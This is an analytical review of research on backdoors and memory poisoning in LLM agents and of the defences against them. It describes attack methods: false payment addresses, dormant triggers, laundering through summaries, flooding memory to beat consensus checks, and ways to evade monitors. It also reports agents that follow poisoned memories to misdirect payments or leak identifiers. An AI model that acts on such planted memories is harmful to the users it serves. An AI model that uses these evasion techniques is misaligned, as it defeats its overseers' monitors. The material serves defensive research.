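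The argument depends on the false labels, so it would not expose Khaddaj and colleagues' pictures of cats in hats, which were all correctly labeled.

### Defending without detection

Since some backdoors are undetectable, Goldwasser and colleagues recommend looking for ways to neutralise any backdoor a model might have, without first establishing that it has one. They discuss three such methods, all with serious limits.

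A client could demand a cryptographic proof that the trainer ran the agreed algorithm correctly. The client would also have to supply the random numbers used in training or verify where they came from, since an attacker can plant a backdoor by manipulating only those numbers. Producing the proof takes considerably more work than the training. This approach suits a client who only rents computers, but not one who relies on the trainer's expertise to design the method. It also wouldn't help if the agreed data already contained poison.

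The client could instead train the model a little further to try to disrupt the backdoor, but Goldwasser and colleagues show that their signature-based backdoors can survive this. The client could also add random noise to every input so that a small trigger no longer works. However, the client has to know how large the trigger can be to choose the amount of noise, and an attacker who knows that amount can use a larger trigger.

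Oblivious defence is a newer approach of this kind. Kaneko, citing a 2025 paper by Goldwasser and others, describes it as removing backdoors without detecting them, and considers it the natural choice when the defender cannot obtain examples of the trigger. A simple mathematical case shows how this can work. Suppose the correct answer f(x) is a linear function, so that f(x) = f(x + r) − f(r) for any r, and that the numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. To find the answer for a suspicious input x without giving x to the model, the defender picks r at random, asks the model for the answers at x + r and r, and subtracts the second from the first. Each of these inputs is completely random on its own, so it is unlikely to contain the trigger. If the model is wrong on 1% of random inputs, the result is wrong at most 2% of the time, even when x contains the trigger. The method requires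 a known mathematical relation between the right answers, and there is no such relation for writing an essay or a program.

A result from control engineering shows a different way to manage without detection. *Data-Driven Control from Poisoned Data* (Shinohara, Sandberg and Johansson, 2026) studies controllers that steer a machine using earlier recordings of its inputs and sensor readings, without a model of how the machine works. Some of the recordings are in protected storage, and an attacker may have altered the rest. The researchers prove that nobody can reliably detect such an attack from the recordings alone.

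The proof uses two situations that leave identical records. In the first, nobody has tampered with anything, and at some moment sensor 1 reads 20 and sensor 2 reads 5. In the second, sensor 1 instead measures the sum of the two quantities and reads 25. The attacker subtracts sensor 2's reading from every stored value of sensor 1, so the record again contains 20 and 5. Any detector has to give the same verdict in both cases. Knowing that the attacker altered only one sensor's recordings doesn't help. An engineer who knew what each sensor measures could check the readings against one another, but here the recordings are the only source of that knowledge.

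The secure controller that Shinohara and colleagues propose therefore starts with only the protected recordings, without trying to detect the attack. It collects new measurements while the machine runs. Once the inputs have varied enough, it uses these measurements to reconstruct clean versions of part of the unprotected recordings, then goes back to using all the sensors. Under the paper's conditions, within a finite time it will almost surely match a standard controller that knows the true model of the machine.

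One of those conditions is that the machine's internal state can be worked out from the protected sensors' measurements. Before the reconstruction, the controller cannot guarantee that quantities measured only by the unprotected sensors will stay within safe limits. The new measurements must also be genuine, and Shinohara and colleagues leave attacks on both the stored and the live data to future work.

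## Controlling what an agent remembers and what a memory may authorise

Shinohara and colleagues' controller can fall back on recordings in protected storage. Most AI agents have no such backup. They keep what the user told them alongside claims from emails and web pages, and Dash and colleagues report that current systems have no robust way to track where each entry came from. A developer can screen memories before the agent saves them, or accept that some poisoned memories will get through and limit what a saved memory may authorise.

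### How memories get written

Dash and colleagues' four channels differ in what starts the write and in what decides the content.

| Channel | What starts the write | What decides the content |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit instruction | Something the agent reads tells it to remember a statement | The instruction itself |
| Standing policy | The agent reads something that seems to fit a general rule in its system prompt, such as "save relevant information" | The model's judgement |
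| Compaction | The conversation grows too long or the session ends, so the agent condenses it | The summarising prompt and the model |
| Experience to procedure | The agent completes a task or recovers from an error, then turns what it did into a reusable procedure | The model's judgement |

Nine weaknesses make these channels exploitable. Two are in the model, which processes instructions and data as a single stream of text and cannot reliably identify a statement's source. Two are in the prompts. The rule for saving memories is usually vague, and the compaction prompt seldom includes an instruction to treat untrusted sources differently.

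The other five are in the surrounding software. Once the agent decides to save a memory, nothing checks it before it is saved. Material from all sources shares one context, so a web page can influence what the agent remembers about the user. An outsider can trigger compaction with a text of the right length. The software saves new procedures without inspecting them. Finally, some agents refine their procedures and treat every run without an error as confirmation, which entrenches a hostile step further each time. Procedures are an especially valuable target because they control what the agent does, whereas a stored fact only informs it.

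To measure the danger, Dash and colleagues built MPBench, a benchmark with 3,240 attacks and 2,997 harmless examples. In the first session of each attack, the agent encounters hostile text during an ordinary task, such as reading a file. A language model acting as judge then checks whether the attacker's statement is in the agent's memory. In a second session, the user asks about a related subject, and the judge checks whether the memory affects the agent's behaviour. They tested two agents, OpenClaw and Nous Research's HERMES, both running OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B.

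They calculated the second success rate only for attacks that had passed the first stage. Multiplying the two rates gives the share of all attempts that worked from start to finish:

| Attack | OpenClaw: stored | OpenClaw: stored and acted on | HERMES: stored | HERMES: stored and acted on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct command to remember something | 18.3% | 8.1% | 42.7% | 36.8% |
| Command that waits for the user to say something like "yes" | 67.9% | 9.4% | 76.0% | 70.5% |
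| Claim repeated until compaction preserves it | 45.1% | 5.1% | 85.2% | 59.5% |
| Plausible false fact | 8.3% | 0.5% | 64.5% | 27.2% |
| False record of a past success | 31.7% | 3.7% | 73.3% | 26.0% |
| Hostile step in a new procedure | Not applicable | Not applicable | 58.3% | 36.0% |

HERMES saves memories more readily than OpenClaw and compacts them at only 2,200 characters. It also copies its stored memory into the system prompt at the start of every session, while OpenClaw reads its memory only when the model runs a search. Dash and colleagues conclude that agents that write and retrieve more freely are easier to poison. This is plausible, but they tested only one model and two agents, which differ in several ways. In the email, Slack and web-browsing cases, the hostile text arrived directly in the prompt, labelled as untrusted, so the rates may differ when an agent fetches it itself.

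### Screening for suspicious wording

Suppose an agent reads a web page while comparing suppliers. The page falsely says that Northfield, one of the user's suppliers, now takes payments at a new email address. The agent saves the claim, and three weeks later the user asks the agent to pay Northfield's latest invoice.

Prompt injection is an attack in which text that a model reads contains commands for it. A detector for such attacks would probably miss this page, because the page gives no command. PromptArmor, the best of the four detectors that Dash and colleagues tested, recognised 84.4% of attacks with telltale wording or patterns but only 42.5% of those that resembled ordinary information. It wrongly flagged 1% of harmless texts. Retraining another detector, PIGuard, on memory poisoning raised the share of ordinary-looking attacks it recognised from 18.3% to 46.7%, but also raised the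 share of harmless texts it wrongly flagged from 0.3% to 5.3%.

Tone made an even greater difference in *When Agents Remember Too Much*. A ChatGPT-based version of PromptArmor caught 85% of hostile emails written as orders but only 6% of those written as polite requests or statements of fact.

### Why harmless-looking memories do harm later

Other filters assess whether a claim is safe to store. Gao, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *MemPoison*, tested a range of them with 1,227 cases at three levels of difficulty:

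- **Direct:** A single record contains the harmful claim, such as a false new address for a company's software service.
- **Combined:** Several plausible records do harm only together. One mentions that the company has two environments for deploying software, another that the new one is faster, and another gives the attacker's address as that of the new environment.
- **Dormant:** A record takes effect only in a certain situation. For example, it tells the agent to copy the month-end financial report to an outside address.

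The researchers connected ten language models to the same memory software and compared each model's answers with and without the poison. With no defence, the share of answers that matched the attacker's aim ranged from 54.7% for GPT-4o to 66.9% for GPT-5. Dormant attacks succeeded most often and made up half of the cases, which raised the overall rate.

| Defence | All cases | Direct | Combined | Dormant |
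|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.6% | 45.4% | 51.7% | 76.7% |
| Memory sanitisation | 27.3% | 8.4% | 29.8% | 37.0% |
| Consistency check | 20.1% | 4.8% | 22.5% | 27.8% |
| Language model as judge | 17.8% | 12.1% | 22.4% | 19.2% |
| Combination of filters | 10.7% | 3.9% | 11.6% | 14.2% |

Memory sanitisation strips suspicious instructions and formatting from a record and admits the rest if its estimated risk is low enough. The combination uses the consistency check, a filter for unusual records, and a ranking that makes memories from less trusted sources less likely to reach the model.

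These rates are probably a little high, because software scored the answers mainly by the words they shared with the expected answers. People who checked a sample of 800 answers agreed with the software that 193 were poisoned, but judged another 63 that it had marked as poisoned to be ambiguous.

Gao and colleagues attribute the pattern to the limited information available to a filter when the agent saves a record. The filter can check that record and perhaps earlier ones, but not later records or the question that will bring them together. To test this explanation, they removed the poisoned records from the model's input and ran the same question again. Removing the single record behind a direct attack turned 95.7% of the poisoned answers clean. Removing all the fragments of a combined attack did so for 88.9%, and removing dormant records for 92.2%.

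They also measured how far each removal moved the answer away from the attacker's target. For two fragments, they defined the interaction as

Ω = Δ₁ + Δ₂ − Δ₁₂

where Δ₁ and Δ₂ are the effects of removing each fragment alone and Δ₁₂ is the effect of removing both. If the attack needs both fragments, removing either one does as much as removing both, so Ω equals Δ₁₂. If the fragments act independently, Ω is zero. The measured averages were 0.176 for Ω and 0.478 for Δ₁₂, which suggests that the fragments depended on each other only in part. Dormant records were not entirely inactive either. Their effect was 0.414 in the triggering situation and 0.242 lower elsewhere, so it was still about 0.17 in ordinary use.

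Screening worked better against this problem than Gao and colleagues' term for it, "structural blind spot", suggests. The judge, a model of only 8 billion parameters, cut dormant attacks by about three quarters, the same proportion as direct ones. An instruction to send financial reports to a stranger at the end of the month looks suspicious long before it takes effect. Each of the four defences in the table was proportionally least effective against combined attacks.

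### The price of a strict filter

The consistency check shows why screening can also block useful memories. It compares a new record with trusted memories and calculates

risk = min(1, 0.45a + 0.35s + 0.20u)

Here a is the overlap in wording with an existing memory, s indicates a conflicting detail such as a different email address, and u indicates words such as "update" or "replace". The filter rejects any record with a risk above 0.58.

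If the agent already has Northfield's old address, the false notice scores 0.55 from the conflict and the word "updated" alone (taking s and u as 1). An overlap of 7% is then enough to reject it. But a genuine notice from Northfield with the same wording would get the same score. If the agent has no earlier address for Northfield, the false notice contradicts nothing and would probably pass.

Without poison, the defences in the table reduced accuracy by at most 1.4 percentage points, from 94.4% to 93.0%. However, the agent only had to use its initial memories in those runs, and the consistency check and the combination admit these without checking them. The runs are therefore weak evidence of how many genuine updates those two defences would discard. For defences with an adjustable threshold, Gao and colleagues aimed to keep 85% of clean memories, so they accepted losing about 15%.

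In a separate test, the researchers moved essential information out of the initial memory and supplied it later as a legitimate update. A filter that rejected every update let only 3.7% of attacks succeed, but the agent answered 2.2% of the questions correctly. The researchers don't report this test for the defences in the table.

*When Agents Remember Too Much* measured both sides of the trade-off for a defence called AM-Sentry, on five memory systems and four language models. AM-Sentry has three policies for saving memories. The lenient one has a language model decide whether a memory would be useful. The middle policy has the model give scores between 0 and 1 for the memory's usefulness, its reliability, how identifiable and trustworthy its origin is, and how much its type could influence the agent. It then calculates

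value = 0.6 × usefulness + 0.4 × reliability

vulnerability = type × (1 − origin)

and saves the memory if the value is above 0.4 and the vulnerability below 0.6.

The middle policy cannot reject the false address for its vulnerability, because contact information has a type score of 0.1, which caps its vulnerability at 0.1 even when the source is unknown. If the model rates the address as essential, the address has a value of at least 0.6 and the agent saves it. The policy would reject an instruction from an untrusted sender, which would have a vulnerability of 0.8. This difference helps explain why the policy still admitted at least 70% of the politely worded poison with GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini-2.5-Flash.

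The strict policy uses seven scores. It rejects a memory outright if the model flags the content as able to redirect messages, leak information or permit unauthorised actions. A second model then checks for signs that the text manipulated the first. This policy would stop the Northfield notice if the first model flagged the new payment address as able to redirect money. On average, the policy admitted 15% of poisoned memories with GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-2.5-Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, but 77% with the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B. When AM-Sentry also screened memories at retrieval, fewer than 12% of attacks succeeded with the three stronger models and 20% with Llama.

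A-Mem, the memory system the paper examines most closely, lost little usefulness. The similarity between its answers and the reference answers fell by up to about 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. ExpeL, which stores examples of past tasks, lost more as the policies became stricter. These results all come from an invented working week of 32 emails and calendar events. The researchers chose AM-Sentry's weights by intuition and tested it only against attackers who did not know about it.

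A stricter threshold does not remove the conflict. In *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, Louck (2026) had language models rate memories for maliciousness from 0 to 100 and varied the score at which the software blocked a memory. The test used three models, with 81 attacks that disguised the source of the poison and 27 legitimate actions.

| Blocking threshold | Attacks that succeeded | Legitimate actions allowed |
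|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 5 | 3.7% | 33.3% |
| 20 | 18.5% | 85.2% |
| 75 | 25.9% | 100% |
| 100 | 55.6% | 100% |

No setting stopped all the attacks while still allowing any legitimate actions. A more accurate judge might do better, but a false payment notice can have the same wording as a true one, and no judge could tell the two apart from the text alone.

### Tying authority to origin

Louck proposes to leave the text out of the decision. A monitor, which is ordinary software outside the model, controls what enters the memory and which actions the agent may carry out. The method, which Louck calls origin-bound authority, works as follows:

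1. When the agent saves a memory, the monitor records the content, the time, the scope and the origin. The origin can be the user, a trusted tool, the agent itself or an untrusted outside source. The monitor determines it from the channel through which the material arrived and ignores any claims in the text.
2. The origin fixes what the memory may do. Memories from the user or a trusted tool may authorise actions. The agent's own notes may inform its answers, and untrusted memories carry no authority.
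3. Anything derived from untrusted material is untrusted too. This includes the agent's summaries of it and the output of any tool that received it as input.
4. Before a consequential action, such as a payment or a change of settings, the monitor checks the detail that matters for security, such as the payee. If that detail came from an untrusted memory, two independent trusted sources must confirm it or the user must approve the action.
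5. The monitor adds its decision to a tamper-proof log.

In the Northfield example, the agent may store the new address and propose a payment to it. The monitor finds that the address came from a web page and looks for confirmation, perhaps in the company's supplier register and from its bank. It finds none, so it asks the user to approve the payment. The approval covers a single payment of this amount to this payee, so nobody can reuse it later.

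The third step matters because an agent can obscure the source of a memory when it summarises. Suppose it condenses the web page into the note "Northfield's payment address has changed." The wording is neutral, and the link to the page may be gone. A defence that trusts the agent's own notes would now accept the attacker's claim. Louck calls this laundering and describes two other forms. In one, a trusted tool repeats text the attacker controls. In the other, several untrusted pages make the same claim and so appear to confirm one another. Under origin-bound authority, the note and the tool's output stay untrusted, and extra web pages do not count as confirmation.

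Two trusted sources count as independent only if they have separate identities and administrators and don't draw on the same data. In Louck's tests, no attack succeeded when the attacker controlled one source, but 67% succeeded when the attacker controlled two independent sources. Requiring three confirmations brought the rate back to zero.

### What the proof covers

Louck checked the design with TLA+, a language for describing systems so precisely that a program can examine every state they can reach. The security property is that no memory of untrusted origin authorises a consequential action unless two independent trusted sources confirm it or the user freshly approves that action. The theorem has three parts:

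- If the decision depends on the text, or on a derivation record that laundering can change, an attacker can violate the property. The checker found an example in which the agent saves untrusted text, paraphrases it and acts on it.
- Without recording the origin at the time of writing, an attacker can also violate the property.
- With origin-bound authority, the property holds in all 3,270 reachable states.

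These results apply to a small model with three memory slots, at most two sessions and a threshold of two confirmations. To extend the last part, the checker also confirmed that if a slightly stronger condition holds, it still holds after any single step. Louck argues by hand that this reasoning doesn't depend on the number of memories or sessions. A fully machine-checked proof for systems of any size does not yet exist.

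The theorem is less surprising than it may sound, because the model's rule for permitting an action is the security property itself. The proof shows that laundering cannot get around this rule, but not that a real monitor can apply it correctly, which depends on the assumptions.

The main assumption is that the monitor always labels the origin correctly. The channels must be authenticated, and the attacker must not control the user's approval channel. If an attacker takes over a trusted tool, the monitor will mark the tool's output as trusted. The label may also mislead without any intrusion. If a user pastes a paragraph from a web page into the chat, it arrives through the user's channel, so the monitor would presumably treat it as the user's statement.

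Tracing information through the language model is also difficult. In the TLA+ model, a paraphrase changes the text of an existing memory but not its origin. A real agent writes a new note, so the monitor has to identify which sources the agent used. It could mark every note as untrusted once the agent has read anything untrusted, but an agent that reads email all day would then have few trusted notes. Louck acknowledges that the monitor can miss a value that the language model assembles from several fragments in its reasoning. Some of the experiments traced values by matching text, which an attacker could evade.

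### Comparison with MemLineage

MemLineage, a defence that Ouyang and Hou published in 2026, also stores a label based on each memory's origin and checks sensitive actions. Louck, who proposes a rival defence, says that MemLineage decides at the time of the action whether a memory descends from an untrusted source, partly by asking a language model, and treats the memory as trusted if the answer is inconclusive. On that account, it would stop the payment to Northfield's false address if the link between the note and the web page survived, but might permit it if the agent's summary had broken that link. Louck also says that MemLineage gives legitimate outside information no route to authorisation.

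Louck compared five kinds of defence, including a lineage rule in the style of MemLineage, on eight language models. "Session tracking" refers to systems that track untrusted data within a session but treat stored memories as clean.

| Defence | Direct attacks that succeeded | Laundered attacks that succeeded | Genuine but unconfirmed actions carried out without asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 68% | 100% |
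| Scoring the content | 0% | 68% | 100% |
| Lineage | 0% | 47% | 0% |
| Session tracking | 84% | 68% | 100% |
| Origin-bound authority | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The lineage rule resisted false corroboration but not attacks that used summaries or repetition by tools. A stricter version refused every action whose derivation was unclear, including legitimate ones. It stopped the attacks that used summaries but still allowed 74% of those that used a trusted tool.

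The zeros for origin-bound authority are largely due to the test software giving every memory its correct origin. The lineage figures are for Louck's version of the rule, and MemLineage itself may perform differently. A test with Mem0, a widely used memory system that rewrites what it stores, is more informative. The labels survived the rewriting, and successful attacks fell from 50% to none in 96 trials. The agent still carried out 95 of 96 legitimate actions, as many as without the defence. Louck also reproduced four published attacks. One of these, Trojan Hippo, the dormant attack by Das and colleagues, succeeded 78% of the time both without a defence and with the lineage rule, but never with origin-bound authority.

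### What the authority rule leaves open

The guarantee covers only consequential actions. If the user asks for Northfield's payment address and pays the invoice personally, the agent can give the false address without triggering the rule. The same applies to a false claim about a medicine, an investment or a job candidate. Louck's system shows where such a claim came from, but Louck reports that poisoned memories still biased answers at a high rate under every defence tested, including this one.

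Checking only a single detail leaves another gap. Suppose a poisoned memory records that the user has already approved an invoice from Northfield, and the agent takes the correct payment address from the company's register. The payee is trusted, so the rule as written allows the payment even though the user never approved it. The rule would also miss a memory that stops the agent from paying a genuine invoice, because the agent takes no action for the monitor to check.

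The rule also restricts useful memories. If Northfield really does change its address and announces this by email, the email has the same untrusted origin as the false web page. The agent can store the new address but cannot use it for a payment until two trusted sources confirm it or the user approves. When Louck removed confirmation by trusted sources, the share of tasks completed fell from 96% to 77%, because legitimate outside information could no longer lead to action. Requiring three confirmations would protect against more compromised sources, but the user would have to decide every case with only two. Nobody has yet measured how often two independent sources exist for an ordinary payment or change of settings, so the number of extra questions for users is unknown.

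## Finding poisoned memories after they are stored

If no rule keeps a false address out, it can stay in an agent's memory for weeks. In the Northfield example, the payment came three weeks after the attack. The record of the first session shows an agent saving a note about a supplier. The record of the payment session shows a legitimate request, an ordinary memory look-up and a payment to the address it returned. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) explains that defences limited to one session fail because the write that plants the false memory and the later read that causes the harm both look normal.

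Defenders can look for a poisoned memory when the agent retrieves it, when the agent acts, or after someone notices a failure. Waiting gives them more evidence, but the memory can cause more damage in the meantime.

### Comparing memories with one another

Most work so far has focused on checking memories when they are retrieved, according to *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026). Unlike screening before storage, these checks can take into account the user's question and the other retrieved entries.

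*A-MemGuard* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) checks whether retrieved memories disagree about what the agent should do. Suppose the agent retrieves five memories about paying Northfield. The defence works out what the agent would do based on each memory alone. If four lead to a payment to the old address and one to a payment to the new address, the software removes the one that differs before the agent decides. It also stores the rejected reasoning as a "lesson" that the agent consults before later actions. The lessons are meant to break a cycle in which an agent saves the result of a poisoned decision as a precedent, which makes the next such error easier to trigger.

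A memory that the check catches on its first retrieval has not yet affected any action. *A-MemGuard* reports that the defence cut attack success by more than 95%, and the survey of threats and defences reports that it reduces the agent's throughput by about 15%.

A consensus is unreliable if most of the memories that form it are forged. *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* (2026), which proposes a rival defence, describes an attack that floods the memory with consistent forged entries until they become the majority. The check then has no basis for rejecting them and might reject the true entries. If only one memory is retrieved, there is nothing to compare it with, and the version of A-MemGuard tested in *MemForm* (2026) skips the check. Like the consistency check that Gao and colleagues tested, A-MemGuard may also reject a genuine change of address, because the first memory of the new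 address disagrees with all the older ones.

*The Misattribution Gap* (Ahad, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) reports an independent test in which A-MemGuard blocked eight of ten legitimate regulatory documents and missed half of the poisoned ones. Ten documents are a small sample. The researchers blame checks tuned to openly hostile wording. That explanation is odd because A-MemGuard compares lines of reasoning, so the version they tested may have differed from the original.

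### Looking for coordinated entries

Flooding a memory leaves traces of its own. Deshmukh, Das and Kiran (2026), in *MemShield*, look for them in the metadata, the record of who wrote each entry, when, and in what context. Their system checks each batch of retrieved memories in up to three tiers:

1. A formula scores the batch for entries written close together in time, entries by the same writer and entries with the same context label. If the score is high enough, the software flags the batch without calling a language model.
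2. Otherwise, a language model estimates how likely each entry is to be malicious. The software flags the batch if the most suspicious entry exceeds a second threshold.
3. The agent uses any batch that passes both tests.

In one example, a user asks whether a vegan could eat a Reuben sandwich, which contains beef. The answer is yes in three of the four retrieved entries, and one account wrote those three within four seconds. Three of the six possible pairs of entries are therefore close in time, which gives 0.50. Two writers produced the four entries, which gives 1 − 2/4 = 0.50, and three of the four share a context label, which gives 0.75. The formula combines these into a score of 0.91, above the threshold of 0.78.

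Deshmukh and colleagues tested 48 combinations of language model, retrieval system and dataset. MemShield's recall averaged 99%, compared with 38% for the language-model judge alone. One model rated so many harmless entries as malicious that no usable threshold existed, and its recall was zero.

The false-positive rate was 9.6%. A statistical method called conformal calibration sets the judge's threshold from 30 clean batches and limits its average false-positive rate to

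0.05 + 1/(30 + 1) ≈ 8.2%

whichever model does the judging. This limit does not cover false alarms from the first tier, and in 23 of the 48 combinations the overall rate exceeded 10%. If one retrieval in 1,000 contained coordinated poison, only about one alarm in a hundred would be correct. The formula alone also had an average recall of 99%, so against these attacks the judge contributed false alarms and hardly any recall.

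The reported 67.8% reduction in calls to the judge would probably be much smaller in ordinary use. Two thirds of the test batches were poisoned, and the first tier stopped nearly all of those before they reached the judge. Clean batches normally go on to the judge, so if almost every batch were clean, the reduction would be about 5%, the share of clean batches that the first tier's threshold is set to flag by mistake.

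An attacker who knows the defence can also disguise the signals. Recall fell to 73% when the attacker rotated between writers, 87% when they spread the entries over time, and 47% when they disguised all three features. The first tier cannot detect an attack that uses only one poisoned entry, such as the Northfield page or the one-email attack by Zhang and colleagues. Deshmukh and colleagues exclude such attacks from their claims. Only the judge could catch them, but *MemLineage* (2026) points out that a content-based filter cannot recognise a laundered summary.

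Like A-MemGuard, MemShield raises its alarm before the agent uses the retrieved batch. Any harm done by then came from earlier retrievals that the check missed or that happened before the operator installed it.

### Reading the order of tool calls

Another approach monitors the agent's actions instead of its memories. Leong (2026) studied attacks in which a stored rule makes an agent email information to an outsider. The paper, *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning*, first appeared in June 2026 as *Forensic Trajectory Signatures*. Its method checks for a memory look-up followed by a send, which every successful attack must contain if the agent can learn the outsider's address only by calling a memory tool.

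Leong found this order in all 289 successful attacks that met the condition, across four models and 87 different scenario configurations. But many runs repeated the same scenario, so by the standard Leong had set in advance, none of the eight groups of tests was varied enough to show that exceptions occur less than 10% of the time.

Whether the pattern appears at all depends on how memories reach the model:

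| Agent design | Look-up visible in the tool log? |
|---|---|
| The agent calls a tool to fetch a memory by name | Yes |
| The agent calls a tool to search its memory | Yes |
| The surrounding software selects memories and inserts them into the prompt | No |
| The software keeps earlier material in the prompt or in a hidden cache | No |

Leong demonstrated the difference with MINJA, an attack that plants false records through ordinary requests to the agent. With GPT-4.1, the pattern appeared in all 80 successful attacks when the agent used a memory tool and in none of 141 when the software inserted the memory. Leong treats the comparison as indicative because it covered few distinct scenarios. Dash and colleagues tested two agents, OpenClaw and HERMES. The rule should work for OpenClaw, which searches its memory on request, but not for HERMES, which copies stored memories into every system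 prompt. An operator can make the software's own retrievals visible by logging them as separate events, which existing monitoring standards allow.

Even where the rule holds, it raises too many false alarms. An honest payment to Northfield, for example, also starts with a look-up of the address. Across 13 models, between 24.7% and 57.6% of harmless sessions showed the pattern. If 1% of sessions were attacks, at most 3.85% of alarms would be correct. With an added check for recipients outside the organisation, the test still flagged 45% of legitimate external emails. An earlier version of the paper recommended the pattern as a first filter for deployed agents, but Leong has withdrawn that recommendation.

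The attack still requires this pattern, so checking for it can narrow an investigation. Under the rule's assumptions, an agent that sent data without consulting its memory did not get the address from a poisoned entry. But the pattern is complete only once the agent sends the message, so a monitor that reads finished logs raises an alert only after at least one harmful action. Holding back every matching message would delay a large share of ordinary work.

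### When the model gets the blame

Someone who notices a failure may still look for the cause in the wrong place. Ahad and colleagues describe a company whose AI agents write reports for its board. The reports begin to include customer identifiers, which breaches privacy rules. The company retrains the model, then retrains it again when the problem returns. The cause is a document in the agents' shared store that imitates a compliance policy and makes the identifiers seem mandatory.

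The company is invented, but the researchers built the system and tested 70 such documents. Adding the document made the agents disclose more identifiers in 65 cases, and in 59 of those the agents cited the false policy as their authority in their reasoning. With 14 of the more effective documents, a measure of safe behaviour had fallen to 19.3% of its starting level by the fifth session, the first later point that the researchers measured, and was the same after 20 sessions. The attack's success rate across outputs was 87.7% when judged by a language model, but 19.5% when measured by a plain text search for the prohibited fields.

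Two of the four safety classifiers tested raised alarms, although the paper's abstract states that all four detected nothing at 510 checkpoints. LlamaGuard 3 flagged 20% of the final reports but no documents at retrieval. WildGuard flagged 30% of the final reports, 14.3% of the documents on upload, and a few at retrieval. When the researchers rewrote five of the documents as blunt commands, WildGuard blocked four of them on upload. AprielGuard, which its developers trained specifically to recognise memory poisoning, flagged nothing at 508 checkpoints, and Granite Guardian also flagged nothing.

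The abstract's claim that "the attribution system" blamed the model in all 64 documented failures also needs qualifying. Ahad and colleagues applied three automated methods for finding the cause of a failure:

| Method | Blamed memory | Blamed the model | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the whole log at once | 32 | 32 | 0 |
| Narrows down the log by halves | 0 | 64 | 0 |
| Goes through the log step by step | 0 | 0 | 64 |

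Even on failures that involved no attack, the methods' published accuracy was only 53.5%. The experiment shows that automated tools can misidentify the cause of a failure, but it did not test human investigators.

Ahad and colleagues also give a proof that a poisoned agent and a badly trained one can produce identical session logs, so logs alone may not reveal the cause of a fault. To tell the two apart, an investigator can rerun the task without the suspect memory, as Gao and colleagues did in their tests, and see whether the fault disappears.

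### Tracing a failure back to a memory

Tan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *MemAudit*, base their audit on the same kind of test. The auditor starts with one or more observed failures, each consisting of a request, the harmful answer and the memories the agent had retrieved. The software removes one of those memories, repeats the request and compares the results:

influence(m) = h(original answer) − h(answer without memory m)

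Here h is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 for a harmless one. A memory has an influence of 1 if removing it makes a harmful answer harmless. The software adds up these influence scores over all the observed failures.

Replay has a blind spot, because two poisoned memories may support the same false answer. Removing either one changes nothing, so both score zero. MemAudit therefore also examines the structure of the whole memory store. It links entries on similar subjects, and a separate language model checks whether linked entries contradict each other. For each memory it calculates

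anomaly(m) = Σ contradiction(m, m′) × similarity(m, m′)

over the linked memories m′. An entry that contradicts many close neighbours gets a high score. After putting both scores on a common scale, the software ranks the memories by

suspicion(m) = 0.6 × influence(m) + 0.4 × anomaly(m)

and deletes those at the top. It scores everything before deleting anything, so one deletion cannot distort the evidence against another memory.

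Tan and colleagues tested the audit on two versions of MINJA. In one, the word "food" in a multiple-choice question made the agent give a wrong answer. In the other, a shopping agent that was supposed to buy a toothbrush bought a product the attacker chose. Poison made up 20% of the memories in the first test and 15% in the second. The table gives the attack success rate.

| Task and model | Before the audit | Replay only | Structure only | Both |
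|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, GPT-4o | 70.0% | 32.0% | 46.0% | 0% |
| Questions, GPT-4o-mini | 50.0% | 34.0% | 32.0% | 0% |
| Questions, DeepSeek | 70.0% | 28.0% | 49.0% | 10.0% |
| Shopping, GPT-4o | 83.3% | 48.3% | 47.2% | 0% |
| Shopping, GPT-4o-mini | 80.0% | 46.1% | 45.0% | 0% |
| Shopping, DeepSeek | 80.0% | 45.6% | 50.0% | 0% |

Deleting the same number of memories at random made almost no difference, so the ranking is clearly better than chance. However, successful attacks fell to zero only when influence had a weight of 0.6. At 0.4 or 0.8, between 19% and 40% of attacks still succeeded, and an auditor would not know the best weight in advance. The researchers also measured success on the same tasks that had supplied the failures, so the figures do not show whether the cleaned memory is safe for new requests. The paper gives DeepSeek's rate at 20% poison as 10% in one place and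 0% in another.

The audit becomes unreliable when a large share of the memories are poisoned. At 25% poison, between 40% and 70% of attacks on the question task survived, and at 24%, attacks on the shopping task succeeded as often as before or slightly more often. At these levels, the poisoned memories support one another, and the true entries start to look like the anomalies. Even in a large memory, an attacker may need to reach that share only among the entries on one subject. Tan and colleagues suggest rollback or a wider clean-up for such cases.

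*Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) found MINJA far less effective when the memory already contained legitimate entries, as it would in regular use, so MINJA is not the hardest test either.

Ahad and colleagues built a simpler audit for their false policies. It removes the most frequently retrieved documents one at a time and reruns the agents until the violation stops. It identified the right document in 21 of the 24 cases in which the violation could be reproduced, and flagged no document in 14 harmless cases. In the three misses, the model kept disclosing patient identifiers after the document was removed, apparently because it was repeating a pattern from its own earlier reports.

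Both audits can begin only after somebody has noticed a failure, and by then the poisoned memory may have caused others that nobody noticed. The auditor also needs to know which memories the agent retrieved. If the software did not log this, Tan and colleagues propose repeating the retrieval, but the result may differ if the stored memories have changed since.

### Planted recommendations in practice

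Researchers built all the attacks described so far. In a study published in February, Microsoft (2026) looked for real ones. Over 60 days, its security researchers examined links to AI assistants in email traffic and found 50 different prompts, from 31 companies in 14 industries, designed to plant a promotional memory.

The prompts usually came from a "Summarize with AI" button on a company's website. Clicking it opened the user's assistant with a pre-filled prompt to summarize the page and remember the company as a trusted source. Some prompts contained whole passages of advertising. The companies were all real businesses, including a security vendor, and several sold health or financial services. Microsoft traced the practice to free tools that add such buttons to a website and are marketed as improving a company's "presence in AI memory".

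The study counted attempts, not how many assistants stored the recommendation or how many answers changed as a result. Success varied between assistants and over time, and Microsoft could no longer reproduce several previously reported cases. The 31 companies were planting the recommendations, although Ahad and colleagues cite them as organisations caught in the loop of pointless retraining they describe.

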